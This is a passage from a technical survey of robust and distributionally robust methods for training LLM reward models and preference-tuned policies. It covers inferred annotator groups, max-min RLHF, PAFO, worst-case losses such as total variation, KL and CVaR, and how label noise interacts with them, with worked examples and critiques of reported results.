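3. Retrain each model with the Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons of its assigned annotators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the models stop changing.

In the running example, suppose each annotator makes five comparable judgments and the two models start by predicting A with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2. The first model gives the higher product for anyone who chose A at least three times, so assigning annotators by this product puts 0.9% of the majority and 5.8% of the minority in the wrong group. Refitting the models changes the probabilities to 0.90 and 0.18, and no assignments change after that.

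If each annotator gives only one judgment, the same procedure assigns everyone who chose A to the first model and everyone else to the second. Refitting then moves the predictions to 1 and 0, and the training loss falls to zero. The two groups, with 76% and 24% of annotators, reflect only which answer each annotator gave. Testing the models on held-out judgments by the same annotators would reveal this. Held-out judgments can also help to choose the number of groups, which must be set before the procedure is run.

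The main test used 60 simulated training users, 30 from each of two groups with opposing preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues report that the procedure clustered every user correctly after four iterations. This result is encouraging, but the test was easy because the groups were equal in size, the number of groups was known, and GPT-4 followed a fixed instruction for each group. Real annotators may hold mixed or weaker preferences.

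### Protecting the worst-off group in the policy step

The reward models feed into a max-min objective for the policy π:

maximize over π: the lowest mean reward of any group, minus β × KL

where β × KL is the usual penalty for drifting from the reference policy. At each iteration, the algorithm computes every group's mean reward under the current policy, picks the lowest, and takes an ordinary reinforcement-learning step on that group's reward. Sagawa and colleagues found a similar rule for group DRO unstable in some settings.

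Each reward model still trains on the average loss over its own annotators, so max-min training makes the policy robust but not the reward models. If the minority's reward model is inaccurate, the policy is optimized against an inaccurate score for the minority. Group DRO instead changes how a reward model learns, so it doesn't protect groups during later policy training, which may maximize that model's average reward without considering them.

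Taking a minimum across reward models also requires comparable scores, which preference pairs don't provide. Suppose one policy gives groups A and B mean rewards of 1.0 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.7. Max-min selects the second policy because its lowest reward is higher. Adding 1 to every score in B's model changes none of the preferences it predicts, but the lowest rewards become 1.0 and 0.6, so max-min now selects the first. Poddar and colleagues note that the learned scale of rewards may also vary greatly between users, and they bound the rewards to limit this. Subtracting each group's mean reward under the reference policy would remove the effect of adding a constant, but differences in scale would remain.

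Chakraborty and colleagues compared policies by their win rate against the original Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 as the judge. The results for each pair of groups, in per cent, were:

| What the two groups prefer | Max-min | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple / expert-level answers | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| Concise / informative answers | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
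| Friendly / unfriendly answers | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

Max-min raised the lower of the two win rates by 8.5 to 12.4 points compared with a single reward model trained at 10:1. But the max-min policy appears to have used reward models trained on equal numbers of users, so the 1:1 column is the fairer comparison, and the gains there were 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points. The evaluation had only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. All three gains are positive, which is some evidence that max-min helps, but the size of the benefit remains very uncertain.

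### When the minority is small

A separate reward model for a small group has little data to learn from. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated a smaller experiment from the max-min work, in which a majority prefers positive film reviews and a minority prefers concise ones. They varied the minority's share from 1% to 20% and found that the max-min policy's scores for the two groups were nearly equal only when the share reached about 20%.

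The 20% figure probably doesn't transfer to other datasets, because estimation error depends on how many comparisons a group supplies and how hard its preferences are to learn. A 1% group in a dataset of 20,000 pairs supplies 200 comparisons, the same number as a 20% group in a dataset of 1,000.

Mukherjee and colleagues propose to learn part of the reward from everyone. They assume that group membership is known, and write the parameters of group u as

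θ(u) = B × w(u)

The matrix B has K columns, each representing a trait that may matter to several groups, and w(u) contains the group's weights on these traits. All comparisons train B, while w(u) depends on the group's own comparisons. GPT-2's internal state has 768 numbers, so a separate linear reward for each group has 768 parameters. With K = 2 and weights that sum to one, the minority's data would only have to determine one number once B is known. The policy step is again max-min, with a deduction for uncertain rewards.

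They also give an error bound that shrinks with the size of the whole dataset instead of the group's own size. As stated, the bound can't hold for every group. If a group supplied no comparisons, the training loss wouldn't depend on its weights, so training wouldn't limit its error. With two groups and K of at least 2, B can also store each group's parameters in its own column. The best fit is then the same as with separate models, so any gain has to come from how training reaches a solution.

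The experiments used new preferences. For film reviews, the minority wanted a mixture of positive tone (70%) and brevity (30%), while the majority wanted brevity. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the minority mostly wanted guiding questions and the majority mostly wanted short answers. The table gives the minority's mean score and the win rate, in per cent, against a max-min policy trained on the true rewards:

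| Task and minority share | Score, separate | Score, shared | Win rate, separate | Win rate, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 21.4 | 25.3 |
| Reviews, 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 25.2 | 26.0 |
| Reviews, 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 28.3 | 31.8 |
| Reviews, 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 24.0 | 31.5 |
| GSM8K, 1% | 0.24 | 0.31 | 19.9 | 29.7 |
| GSM8K, 5% | 0.14 | 0.29 | 4.9 | 25.3 |
| GSM8K, 10% | 0.19 | 0.29 | 11.4 | 28.9 |
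| GSM8K, 15% | 0.32 | 0.28 | 30.5 | 24.9 |
| GSM8K, 20% | 0.30 | 0.27 | 31.7 | 22.8 |

The shared layer raised the minority's score at every minority share up to 10%. On GSM8K, separate models did better at 15% and 20%, where the minority had more data of its own. This fits the idea that sharing helps when data is scarce. But separate models did worse at 5% than at 1%, and the shared model's score fell slightly as the minority grew. Variation between training runs could explain both results, as well as some of the differences between the methods. These scores are for policies, so they are only indirect evidence of how accurately the reward models rank held-out pairs.

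### Users whose preferences few others share

*PAFO* measures reward-model accuracy directly and groups users by how common their preferences are. In Personal-LLM, its first dataset, each of 100 simulated users weights the scores of ten existing reward models. A user's support rate is the share of other users who would make the same choice, averaged over that user's pairs. The 15% of users with the lowest rates form the minority. The second dataset, DSP, has 500 simulated users who each prefer one of five styles. Three of the styles are preferred by 5% of users each, and these users form the minority. The other two styles are preferred by 25% and 60% of users.

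Training has three stages:

1. Train a reward model on everyone's data, with a learned representation of each user and examples of that user's past choices as extra inputs.
2. Fine-tune a copy on each minority group.
3. Start a final model from one of these minority specialists and train it on all the data. Its loss combines the Bradley-Terry loss with a penalty for departing from the preference probabilities of the specialist for each pair's group.

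The final model needs the user's identity and history but no group label. Test accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Method | Personal-LLM, all | Minority | Majority | DSP, all | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 83.2 | 56.7 | 87.9 | 71.7 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| Poddar and colleagues' method | 81.3 | 50.3 | 86.7 | 70.2 | 30.9 | 77.2 |
| User representation only | 86.5 | 70.3 | 89.3 | 77.1 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
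| User representation, reweighted | 87.6 | 73.3 | 90.1 | 75.8 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| PAFO | 88.7 | 75.0 | 91.1 | 78.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

Most of the minority's improvement comes from giving the model the user's identity, which accounts for 38 of the 43 points between the ordinary model and PAFO on DSP. The hidden user types of Poddar and colleagues didn't help the minority here, so a model that can represent different preferences doesn't necessarily learn the rare ones.

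The comparison with reweighting is weaker than it looks. *PAFO* tried minority weights of only 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, whereas inverse-size weighting would use about 5.7 for a 15% minority. The lead on Personal-LLM is five of the minority's 300 test pairs. *PAFO* also has no group DRO baseline. Its minority accuracy on DSP pools three styles, so it may hide a lower accuracy on one of them.

Fine-tuning on the minority alone raised minority accuracy to 86.7% on Personal-LLM and 82.7% on DSP, but lowered majority accuracy to 74.5% and 49.4%. The final model achieved only about a third of that gain for the minority, but avoided the loss for the majority.

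Neither dataset tests whether the method could find its groups in real data. The support rates come from the simulated users' complete scoring functions, which cover even pairs the users never judged, and the DSP styles are known from the start. With real annotators, a developer would have to estimate support from overlapping comparisons or from a model's predictions.

### Mistakes as a sign of a hidden group

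*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes several methods from classifier research for inferring groups without knowing who supplied each label. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a classifier, then trains again with more weight on the examples the first model got wrong. Environment inference also uses a model's errors to divide the data. GEORGE clusters a trained classifier's internal features and applies group DRO to the clusters.

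Errors are informative when most of them come from one group. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the data, and the model is wrong on 60% of that group and 2% of everything else. The group then accounts for 61% of all errors.

In preference data, many more errors fall outside the minority group. If the group makes up 5% of pairs and has an error rate of 60%, against 25% for the rest, then errors in the group are 0.05 × 0.60 = 3% of all pairs and errors outside it are 0.95 × 0.25 = 23.75%. The group accounts for only about 11% of all errors. However much weight JTT gave to the errors, the group's share of training could rise from 5% to about 11% at most, and much of the extra weight would go to mislabelled pairs, as it also does with some losses that use no groups.

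Linking errors by annotator makes the signal much stronger. Suppose the error rates are the same as before, each annotator judges 20 pairs, errors are independent, and the 5% group consists of all the comparisons from certain annotators. Flagging every annotator whose choices the model gets wrong at least ten times would catch 87% of the minority's annotators, and 77% of those flagged would belong to the minority. Chance errors no longer dominate because each decision to flag uses 20 comparisons. Linking errors this way doesn't help when the hidden group is a kind of prompt.

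When features come from the prompt and the responses, two annotators who make opposite choices on the same pair have the same features. Clustering those features, as GEORGE does, might separate code from poetry, but it can't separate people unless the features also include their choices.

### Group definitions that people can read

Clusters and error sets are hard to inspect. Ravuru and Srivastava instead use a language model to propose surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. They use statistical tests to keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. They also edit each pattern out of the text while preserving the meaning, and check whether the classifier's prediction changes. Each group is defined by a label and the presence or absence of a pattern, so its definition is easy to read.

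They tested this on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Six of the ten patterns contained words for demographic identities, and together these covered all eight identities in the dataset's annotations except "male" and "female". Retraining the last layer of a BERT classifier on balanced groups raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in an earlier result that used hand-labelled groups. Average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. JTT was unusable here because the original classifier misclassified only about 3% of examples, too few for the reweighted training to converge.

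Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the discovery stage to RewardBench 2. In its safety questions, the strongest pattern was an apologetic refusal, with an odds ratio of 161. In the questions that test for on-topic answers, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned features such as length and formatting. In the questions on precise instruction following, none of the 95 candidate patterns survived.

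They did not train a reward model on these groups, so the patterns are only candidates. An apologetic refusal is often the right response to a dangerous request, so a reward model that stopped using this evidence would get worse. The editing test doesn't settle such cases, because removing a refusal changes what the response does. Because the patterns describe texts, they also would not reveal two groups of annotators who disagree about the same text.

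### What a wrong assignment does to the objective

Suppose a true minority has 10% of the pairs and a mean loss of 1.2, while the majority's mean loss is 0.4. If assignment mistakes are random and equally likely in both groups, the inferred groups look like this:

| Pairs assigned correctly | True minority pairs in the inferred minority | Loss, inferred minority | Loss, inferred majority |
|---|---|---|---|
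| 100% | 100% | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 31% | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.48 | 0.48 |

If the majority is nine times as large as the minority and 90% of the pairs in each group are assigned correctly, half of the inferred minority comes from the majority. Group DRO would still shift weight towards the inferred minority, but half the pairs that receive it wouldn't need it. When assignment is no better than chance, all inferred groups have the same loss, so group DRO has no worse group to upweight. If the assignment mistakes are random, the worst-group loss measured on inferred groups can't exceed the true one, so it can make the model look safer than it is.

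Grouping mistakes that depend on the loss are different because they can make a group's loss too high or too low. A group made up of the pairs the model gets wrong always has a loss of at least 0.69, and it never includes minority pairs with low loss. Its loss may be higher than that of any real group, in which case training would concentrate on mislabelled pairs. Expectation-maximization makes group losses too low because it assigns annotators to whichever model already fits them best. In the one-judgment case, both inferred groups had zero loss even though neither was a real group.

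Merging people with opposing preferences also raises a group's noise floor. An inferred group with equal numbers from the two populations in the running example would choose A 55% of the time. Its noise floor would be 0.69, so group DRO would keep giving it weight, as with the creative-writing pairs. Careless annotators who choose at random also have a noise floor of 0.69, and a clustering algorithm may well find them first because their choices differ from everyone else's. Subtracting each group's best attainable loss would stop group DRO from concentrating weight on either group, but it would not separate the merged populations.

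### Validation still needs some group labels

Inferring groups removes the need for group labels in training, but a developer still needs them to choose the number of groups, the strength of regularization or the stopping time. If the developer tunes on the inferred groups, a population that the algorithm missed in training stays hidden in validation too. Ravuru and Srivastava could report that their patterns missed two identities only because CivilComments has human annotations. They also measured worst-group accuracy on those annotated groups. The simulated groups in *MaxMin-RLHF* and *PAFO* also had known members.

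A small labelled sample may be enough, because measuring accuracy on a group takes less data than learning the group's preferences. With 500 labelled pairs per group, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points. That is small enough to detect the 28-point fall in minority accuracy that Chakraborty and colleagues observed, but too large to reliably detect the 1.7-point difference between PAFO and reweighting.

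Even without group labels, accuracy can be computed for each annotator. *PAFO* reports how widely these accuracies vary. For its own method, the standard deviation across Personal-LLM users is about 12 points. With 20 test pairs per user, sampling noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7 points. The lowest scores are therefore partly due to chance, and a second set of comparisons from the same annotators is needed to identify those whose preferences the model consistently mispredicts.

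## Robust losses over individual preference pairs

Training can also optimize for the worst case without annotated or inferred groups. The ambiguity set then contains all distributions close to the data, so the adversary can put extra weight on any preference pair. This protects groups that nobody thought to define. But the weights depend only on the losses, and mislabeled pairs often have some of the highest losses, so they can get extra weight too.

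### Ways to measure distance from the data

Suppose a dataset or batch has n pairs, each with weight 1/n, and let ℓ(i) be the loss on pair i. The ambiguity set contains every reweighting q whose distance from these equal weights is at most a radius ρ. The worst-case weights depend on how we measure the distance:

- **Total variation** is half the sum of |q(i) − 1/n|, which is the total weight that moves from some pairs to others. The worst case takes ρ of the weight from the pairs with the lowest losses and gives it all to the pair with the highest.
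- **Chi-squared distance** is half the mean of (n × q(i) − 1)², in the convention of Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. The worst-case weights rise in a straight line with the loss. If none of them reaches zero, the robust loss is the mean loss plus √(2ρ × the variance of the losses).
- **Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence** is the sum of q(i) × log(n × q(i)). The worst-case weights are proportional to e^(ℓ(i)/τ), where the temperature τ falls as the radius grows. The robust loss is the minimum over τ > 0 of τρ + τ × log(mean of e^(ℓ/τ)).

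Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean loss over the worst fraction α of the pairs. It is also the highest expected loss over an ambiguity set that contains every reweighting of the data that gives no pair more than 1/α times its original weight. We can compute it without sorting the losses, as the minimum over c of c + (mean of max(ℓ − c, 0)) / α.

Take ten pairs, five with a loss of 0.1, three with 0.3, one with 0.7 and one with 3.0. The mean loss is 0.51. With total variation and a radius of 0.2, the adversary removes all the weight from two of the easiest pairs and adds it to the hardest. The robust loss is 0.51 + 0.2 × (3.0 − 0.1) = 1.09, and the hardest pair's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The other distances give:

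| Objective | Five pairs at 0.1 | Three pairs at 0.3 | Pair at 0.7 | Pair at 3.0 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| Total variation, ρ = 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.09 |
| Chi-squared, ρ = 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 1.05 |
| KL, τ = 2 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 1.09 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.85 |

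If the last pair is mislabelled, an error has the most influence on training under all four robust objectives. A pair's influence depends on both its weight and how steep its loss is, and the Bradley-Terry loss is steepest for pairs that the model ranks wrongly. The last pair supplies 35% of the total gradient with respect to the margins under average-loss training, and 65% with total variation.

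Wasserstein distance works differently. It measures the cost of moving one distribution onto another, so the adversary can change the pairs themselves instead of their weights. For a small radius, the robust loss is approximately

mean loss + ρ × √(mean of ‖∇ℓ‖²)

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of a pair's loss with respect to the pair's own data. Text is discrete, so an implementation has to use a numerical representation such as an embedding. The penalty discourages rewards that change sharply between similar inputs.

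If the reward is a linear function of fixed features, a pair's gradient has length σ(−m) × ‖w‖, where m is the pair's margin and w is the vector of reward parameters. The mislabelled pair then supplies 64% of the sum under the square root. But σ(−m) never exceeds 1, a limit that KL weights don't have, so a pair that is wrong by a huge margin has little more effect on the penalty than one wrong by a moderate margin.

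### Total variation on 400,000 pairs

Mandal and colleagues ran the main experiment on explicit reward models. They changed only one step of ordinary training. For each batch, they computed the loss of every pair, found the weights within a total-variation distance of ρ that maximize the weighted loss, and took a gradient step on that loss. They proved that this converges for rewards that are linear in fixed features. For neural reward models, they kept the best model found during training.

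The adversary reweights one batch at a time, so its effect depends on the batch size. At a radius of ρ, the hardest pair in a batch of n gets a weight of 1/n + ρ. Mandal and colleagues used 16 pairs per processor. If each processor computes its own weights, the hardest pair gets 4.2 times its usual weight at a radius of 0.2 and 7.4 times at 0.4. At a radius of 1, only the hardest pair affects the update.

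They trained reward models from Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B for two epochs on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a public collection of preference data, and tested them on RewardBench. The average below is the plain mean of the four categories. The lowest category was Chat-Hard for both models at every radius. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Radius | Gemma, average | Gemma, lowest category | Gemma, reasoning | Mistral, average | Mistral, lowest category |
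|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3 | 45.0 | 66.8 | 79.3 | 61.4 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 | 44.3 | 68.9 | 77.6 | 59.4 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 42.5 | 71.4 | 78.8 | 56.1 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 33.5 | 52.1 | 69.1 | 46.3 |
| 0.6 | 56.2 | 33.6 | 50.5 | 66.8 | 40.1 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 | 37.3 | 47.4 | 63.2 | 42.5 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 32.3 | 44.7 | 66.4 | 46.1 |

Mandal and colleagues conclude that robustness helps up to a point and that 0.2 is the best radius. For Gemma, the average at 0.2 is 0.6 points higher than with ordinary training, but with five runs of each, the standard error of this difference is also about 0.6. For Mistral, no radius beats ordinary training.

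The worst-case objective lowered accuracy on Chat-Hard, the category where the reward models were already weakest. Gemma's accuracy fell by 2.5 points at a radius of 0.2, about 3.5 standard errors. Mistral's fell by 5.3 points, although this comes from a single run. Any gain in average accuracy therefore came from other categories.

Most of the gain came from reasoning, where Gemma improved by 4.6 points at a radius of 0.2, with a standard error of 2.4. Mandal and colleagues break this category down for a single run. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 47.7% under ordinary training to 61.7% at 0.2 and 71.1% at 0.4. Mean accuracy on the six programming-language subsets hardly changed, going from 82.8% to 83.9% and then 82.1%. The gains they highlight (23.4 points on mathematics and 2.4 to 5.5 on three of the programming languages) use the best radius for each subset, so they overstate what any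 one model achieved. They don't know why robust training should help with reasoning.

That single run also doesn't show the decline beyond 0.2. Its average was 74.6% at a radius of 0.4 and 73.4% at 1.0, compared with 61.0% and 46.4% over five runs. Both sets of averages appear to be computed the same way, so the difference has to come from variation between runs. At a radius of 1.0, the standard error of 8.7 points implies a standard deviation of about 19 points between runs, compared with 0.9 for ordinary training. A large radius seems to make training unreliable, with some runs unharmed and others close to useless.

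Single runs with chi-squared distance, on data that excluded one of the component datasets, follow the same pattern. The average was 73.0% for ordinary training, 74.5% at a radius of 0.2 and 56.5% at 0.4. Another ordinary model trained on the same filtered data scored 73.6%, so the 1.5-point gain is only weak evidence of an improvement. On two other test sets with unfamiliar prompts, HHH Alignment and MT Bench, total-variation training at radii of 0.1 and 0.2 changed Gemma's accuracy by less than a point.

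### How label errors shrink the margin

Label errors could explain both the small benefit and the collapse. Suppose all pairs are equally clear, the model gives each a margin of m in favour of the better response, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Average-loss training sets σ(m) to 0.9, the share of correct labels.

With any positive margin, the mislabelled pairs have the highest losses. A total-variation adversary with a radius of 0.2 therefore raises their weight from 10% to 30%, and the best the model can do is set σ(m) to 0.7. CVaR on the worst half of the data raises their weight to 20%. The results are:

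| Objective | Weight on mislabelled pairs | Best σ(m) | Best margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 10% | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 20% | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| Total variation, ρ = 0.2 | 30% | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total variation, ρ = 0.4 | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |

A reward model with a margin of zero has learned nothing. Total variation reduces the margin to zero when the error rate plus the radius is 50%, and CVaR does so when α is twice the error rate. Group DRO would still set σ(m) to 0.9 if the errors were spread evenly over the groups, because every group would have the same loss. It becomes vulnerable to label noise when the noise differs by domain, as with the creative-writing pairs.

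Mandal and colleagues' averages fall sharply between radii of 0.2 and 0.4. In this simple model, any error rate between 10% and 30% would produce such a drop. But they didn't measure label errors, and the run that did well at a radius of 1.0 is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Real pairs also vary in difficulty, so not every pair with a high loss is an error.

### Worst-case losses for policies

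Most of the other experiments apply these losses to policies trained directly on preferences. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) propose two robust versions of DPO that don't need group labels in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. WDPO adds the Wasserstein gradient penalty to the DPO loss, and KLDPO multiplies each pair's loss ℓ by a weight proportional to e^(ℓ/τ).

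Their experiments used three kinds of shift:

1. A reward combined anger and fear, with 10% of the weight on anger in training and other proportions in testing. DPO did best when the test reward was close to the training reward, but its performance dropped as anger gained weight. WDPO and KLDPO stayed stable and beat DPO under the shift.
2. The training reward was an equal mixture of two objectives, such as truthfulness and complexity, from ArmoRM, a reward model with many separate objectives. Xu and colleagues tested the policies on five measures, three of them absent from training. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five, for each of three training mixtures.
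3. ArmoRM scored ten responses to each prompt, and the best and worst became the preference pair. Xu and colleagues then tested the policies on six benchmarks of general ability.

The scores on the third test, on a scale from 0 to 1, include:

| Model and training | Mean of six | Instruction following | Mathematics | Multistep reasoning (MuSR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, DPO | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
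| Llama 3.2 3B, WDPO | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, KLDPO | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, KLDPO (τ = 0.01) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

KLDPO raised the lowest score, mathematics, by 0.11 on the smaller model and 0.19 on the larger, but lowered the larger model's multistep reasoning score by 0.08. These benchmarks measure ability rather than agreement with anyone's preferences. The main comparison does not include the models as they were before preference training, so KLDPO may have preserved abilities that DPO damaged instead of adding new ones.

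The labels in this test were unusually clean because the best and worst of ten responses by ArmoRM's score are far apart, and the same scoring rule ordered every pair. A high loss is therefore more likely to mean a difficult pair than a labeling error, which may be why KLDPO could use temperatures as low as 0.005. At that temperature, a pair whose loss is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight, so one pair would dominate most batches unless the losses in the batch were almost equal. Temperatures this low would probably not work with human preference labels, which are noisier.

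Mandal and colleagues also applied total variation to DPO. The best radii were larger than for their reward models, so a radius that works for a policy may ruin a reward model. Gemma's accuracy on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs rose from 60.9% with ordinary DPO to 64.5% at a radius of 1.0. On MT Bench, its accuracy rose from 61.1% to a peak of 64.4% at a radius of 0.4. One possible reason is that hard pairs have steeper losses, so concentrating on them acts like a higher learning rate in a single epoch of training. No experiment separates this effect from robustness.

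Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, put the worst case into a different algorithm, REBEL. In REBEL, the current policy writes two responses to a prompt, and an existing reward model scores both. Training then fits the policy's change in log-probabilities to the difference in reward, with the loss

((1/η) × [change for response 1 − change for response 2] − [reward 1 − reward 2])²

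where η is a step size. DRO-REBEL minimizes the worst case of this squared loss over a Wasserstein, KL or chi-squared ball. Sahu and Wells report that it beat earlier robust and non-robust methods on the anger and fear task, on ArmoRM's objectives, and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. It takes the reward model as given, though, so it can't repair one that is wrong about a group.

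Xu and colleagues prove that the error in WDPO's and KLDPO's parameters shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many preference pairs. Sahu and Wells point out a gap in the proof, which bounds the sampling error for one fixed policy and then applies the bound to a policy chosen using the same sample. They fill the gap and prove that the error can shrink as n^(−1/2), as in ordinary training, so halving it takes four times as many pairs. Their result still requires linear rewards, a simple class of policies, and enough variety in the data under every distribution in the ambiguity set.

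In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) train policies by having them compete for an annotator's preference. They argue that an average win rate can't distinguish a policy that is always acceptable from one that usually wins but occasionally produces something terrible. They replace the average with CVaR and similar measures, and report better safety with no statistically significant loss in win rate. Their main version takes the worst case over an opponent's responses, so its tail consists of unfavourable comparisons rather than badly fitted preference pairs.

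### Dr. DPO reverses the weights

Dr. DPO has a similar name and derivation but the opposite effect. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduced it to protect DPO against noisy data, including pairs with the wrong response marked as chosen. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, write out its loss, which is equivalent to

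−b × log(mean of e^(−ℓ/b))

where b is a temperature. The weights are proportional to e^(−ℓ/b), with a minus sign that KLDPO doesn't have. The derivation looks for the distribution with the highest expected log-probability of the labels. Log-probability is minus the loss, so this is a best case over the data, not a worst case.

With b = 1, each pair's weight is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the labelled order. In the ten-pair example, the hardest pair, with a loss of 3.0, has a weight of 0.7%, while each of the easiest pairs has 12%. The objective is 0.32, below the mean loss of 0.51. If the hardest pair is mislabelled, it has almost no effect on Dr. DPO training.

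In the earlier length example, average-loss training left a loss of 0.105 on group A, with 90% of the pairs, and 2.303 on group B, with 10%. KL weights with τ = 1 raise group B's share of the training weight to 50%, while Dr. DPO with b = 1 cuts it to 1.2%. That cut is appropriate if group B consists of label errors, but if its pairs come from people who really prefer shorter responses, it removes almost all of their influence on training. The losses are identical in both cases, so no weighting based on the losses alone can be right for both.

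Deciding between the two requires other information. For mathematics and knowledge questions without known answers, Wang and colleagues use the closeness of a vote. A policy answers each question many times, and the most common answer serves as the label. They apply Dr. DPO's weights separately within each prompt, and more strongly where the vote was close. Their full method, which also includes a cache to reduce forgetting, matched or beat the strongest baseline in 24 of 30 settings. Agreement between human annotators could be used the same way for preference pairs, but a close vote may also mean that two populations disagree.

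### Discarding outliers before taking the worst case

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) observed the same weakness outside preference learning. On large tasks where the test data came from a subpopulation of the training data, DRO performed relatively poorly and was very unstable, and they identified sensitivity to outliers as a direct cause. Their method removes the share ε of the data with the highest losses, then takes the worst case over the rest. According to *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024), it repeats this filtering at every gradient update, so a removed example can return once its loss has fallen.

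In the ten-pair example, setting ε = 0.1 removes the pair with a loss of 3.0. CVaR on the worst 20% of the remaining data is 0.52, down from 1.85, and the pair with a loss of 0.7 gets the largest weight. If the removed pair was mislabelled, training concentrates on the hardest correctly labelled pair instead.

Zhai and colleagues report that DORO improved the performance and stability of DRO on large datasets. Whether it would help a reward model depends on whether errors have higher losses than rare but valid preferences. They do not in the length example, where ε = 0.1 removes exactly group B and leaves average-loss training on group A.

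Preference data probably also requires a large ε. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on only about 63% of a small sample, so errors and close calls may make up far more than a few per cent of the pairs. Removing the fifth or more of pairs with the highest losses would remove the errors, but also most pairs that conflict with a common bias such as length.

### Uncertainty about the label alone

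In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2026) propose DPO-PRO, which treats the prompts and responses as reliable and takes the worst case only over the probability that the first response beats the second. It does not reweight the pairs. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, they argue that collecting more data can add prompts and responses but is unlikely to settle what people prefer when the goal is vague, such as giving priority to older people.

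A simplified version shows how this differs from the other losses. Let p be the estimated probability that response 1 is better, and let the adversary change it by at most δ. Now let m be the margin in favour of response 1. The loss changes by m for each unit of change in the probability, so as long as the probability stays between 0 and 1, the worst case is

ordinary loss + δ × |m|

This penalizes confident margins, which fits the description of DPO-PRO in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) as a regularized version of DPO. With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the best σ(m) falls from 0.7 to 0.6. If p is within δ of one half, the best margin is zero.

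If the data give only a hard label, p is 1 and the adversary can only lower it. The penalty then applies only to pairs the model ranks as labelled, as with the label flips in Jian and Yang's method. A mislabelled pair that the model already ranks correctly therefore gains no extra influence.

Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on standard benchmarks and on a maternal health programme in which a language model designs rewards for allocating limited resources. They report that it is consistently more robust to noisy preferences than earlier DPO variants and adds negligible computation. The method guards against overconfidence in the labels, but it leaves every pair's weight unchanged, so a group with 1% of the pairs keeps 1% of the influence. It also does not guard against a change in who uses the model or what they ask.

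### Which groups fit inside the ball

The radius decides whether a group-free objective can protect a whole group. Suppose a group makes up a share s of the data. For the ambiguity set to include data drawn only from that group, total variation needs a radius of at least 1 − s, chi-squared needs (1/s − 1)/2, KL needs log(1/s), and CVaR needs α to be no larger than s:

| Group's share of the data | Total variation | Chi-squared | KL | CVaR, largest α |
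|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.80 | 2.0 | 1.61 | 20% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 4.5 | 2.30 | 10% |
| 1% | 0.99 | 49.5 | 4.61 | 1% |

Group DRO's set contains each group's distribution, whatever the group's size. A total-variation ball with a radius of 0.2 contains a group's distribution only if that group already makes up at least 80% of the pairs. The ball allows a 10% group to grow to 30%, but the adversary will rarely choose that shift when it can pick the highest-loss pairs from every group instead. Full protection for a 10% group would require a radius of 0.9, well beyond the point where Mandal and colleagues' reward models broke down. This may be another reason Chat-Hard didn't improve.

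CVaR gives the clearest guarantee. If its value at α = 10% is 0.6, every group with at least a tenth of the pairs has a mean loss of at most 0.6, including intersections of attributes that nobody listed. But mislabeled pairs also count as a group, and under the simple noise model, the best margin is zero when the error rate is above 5%.

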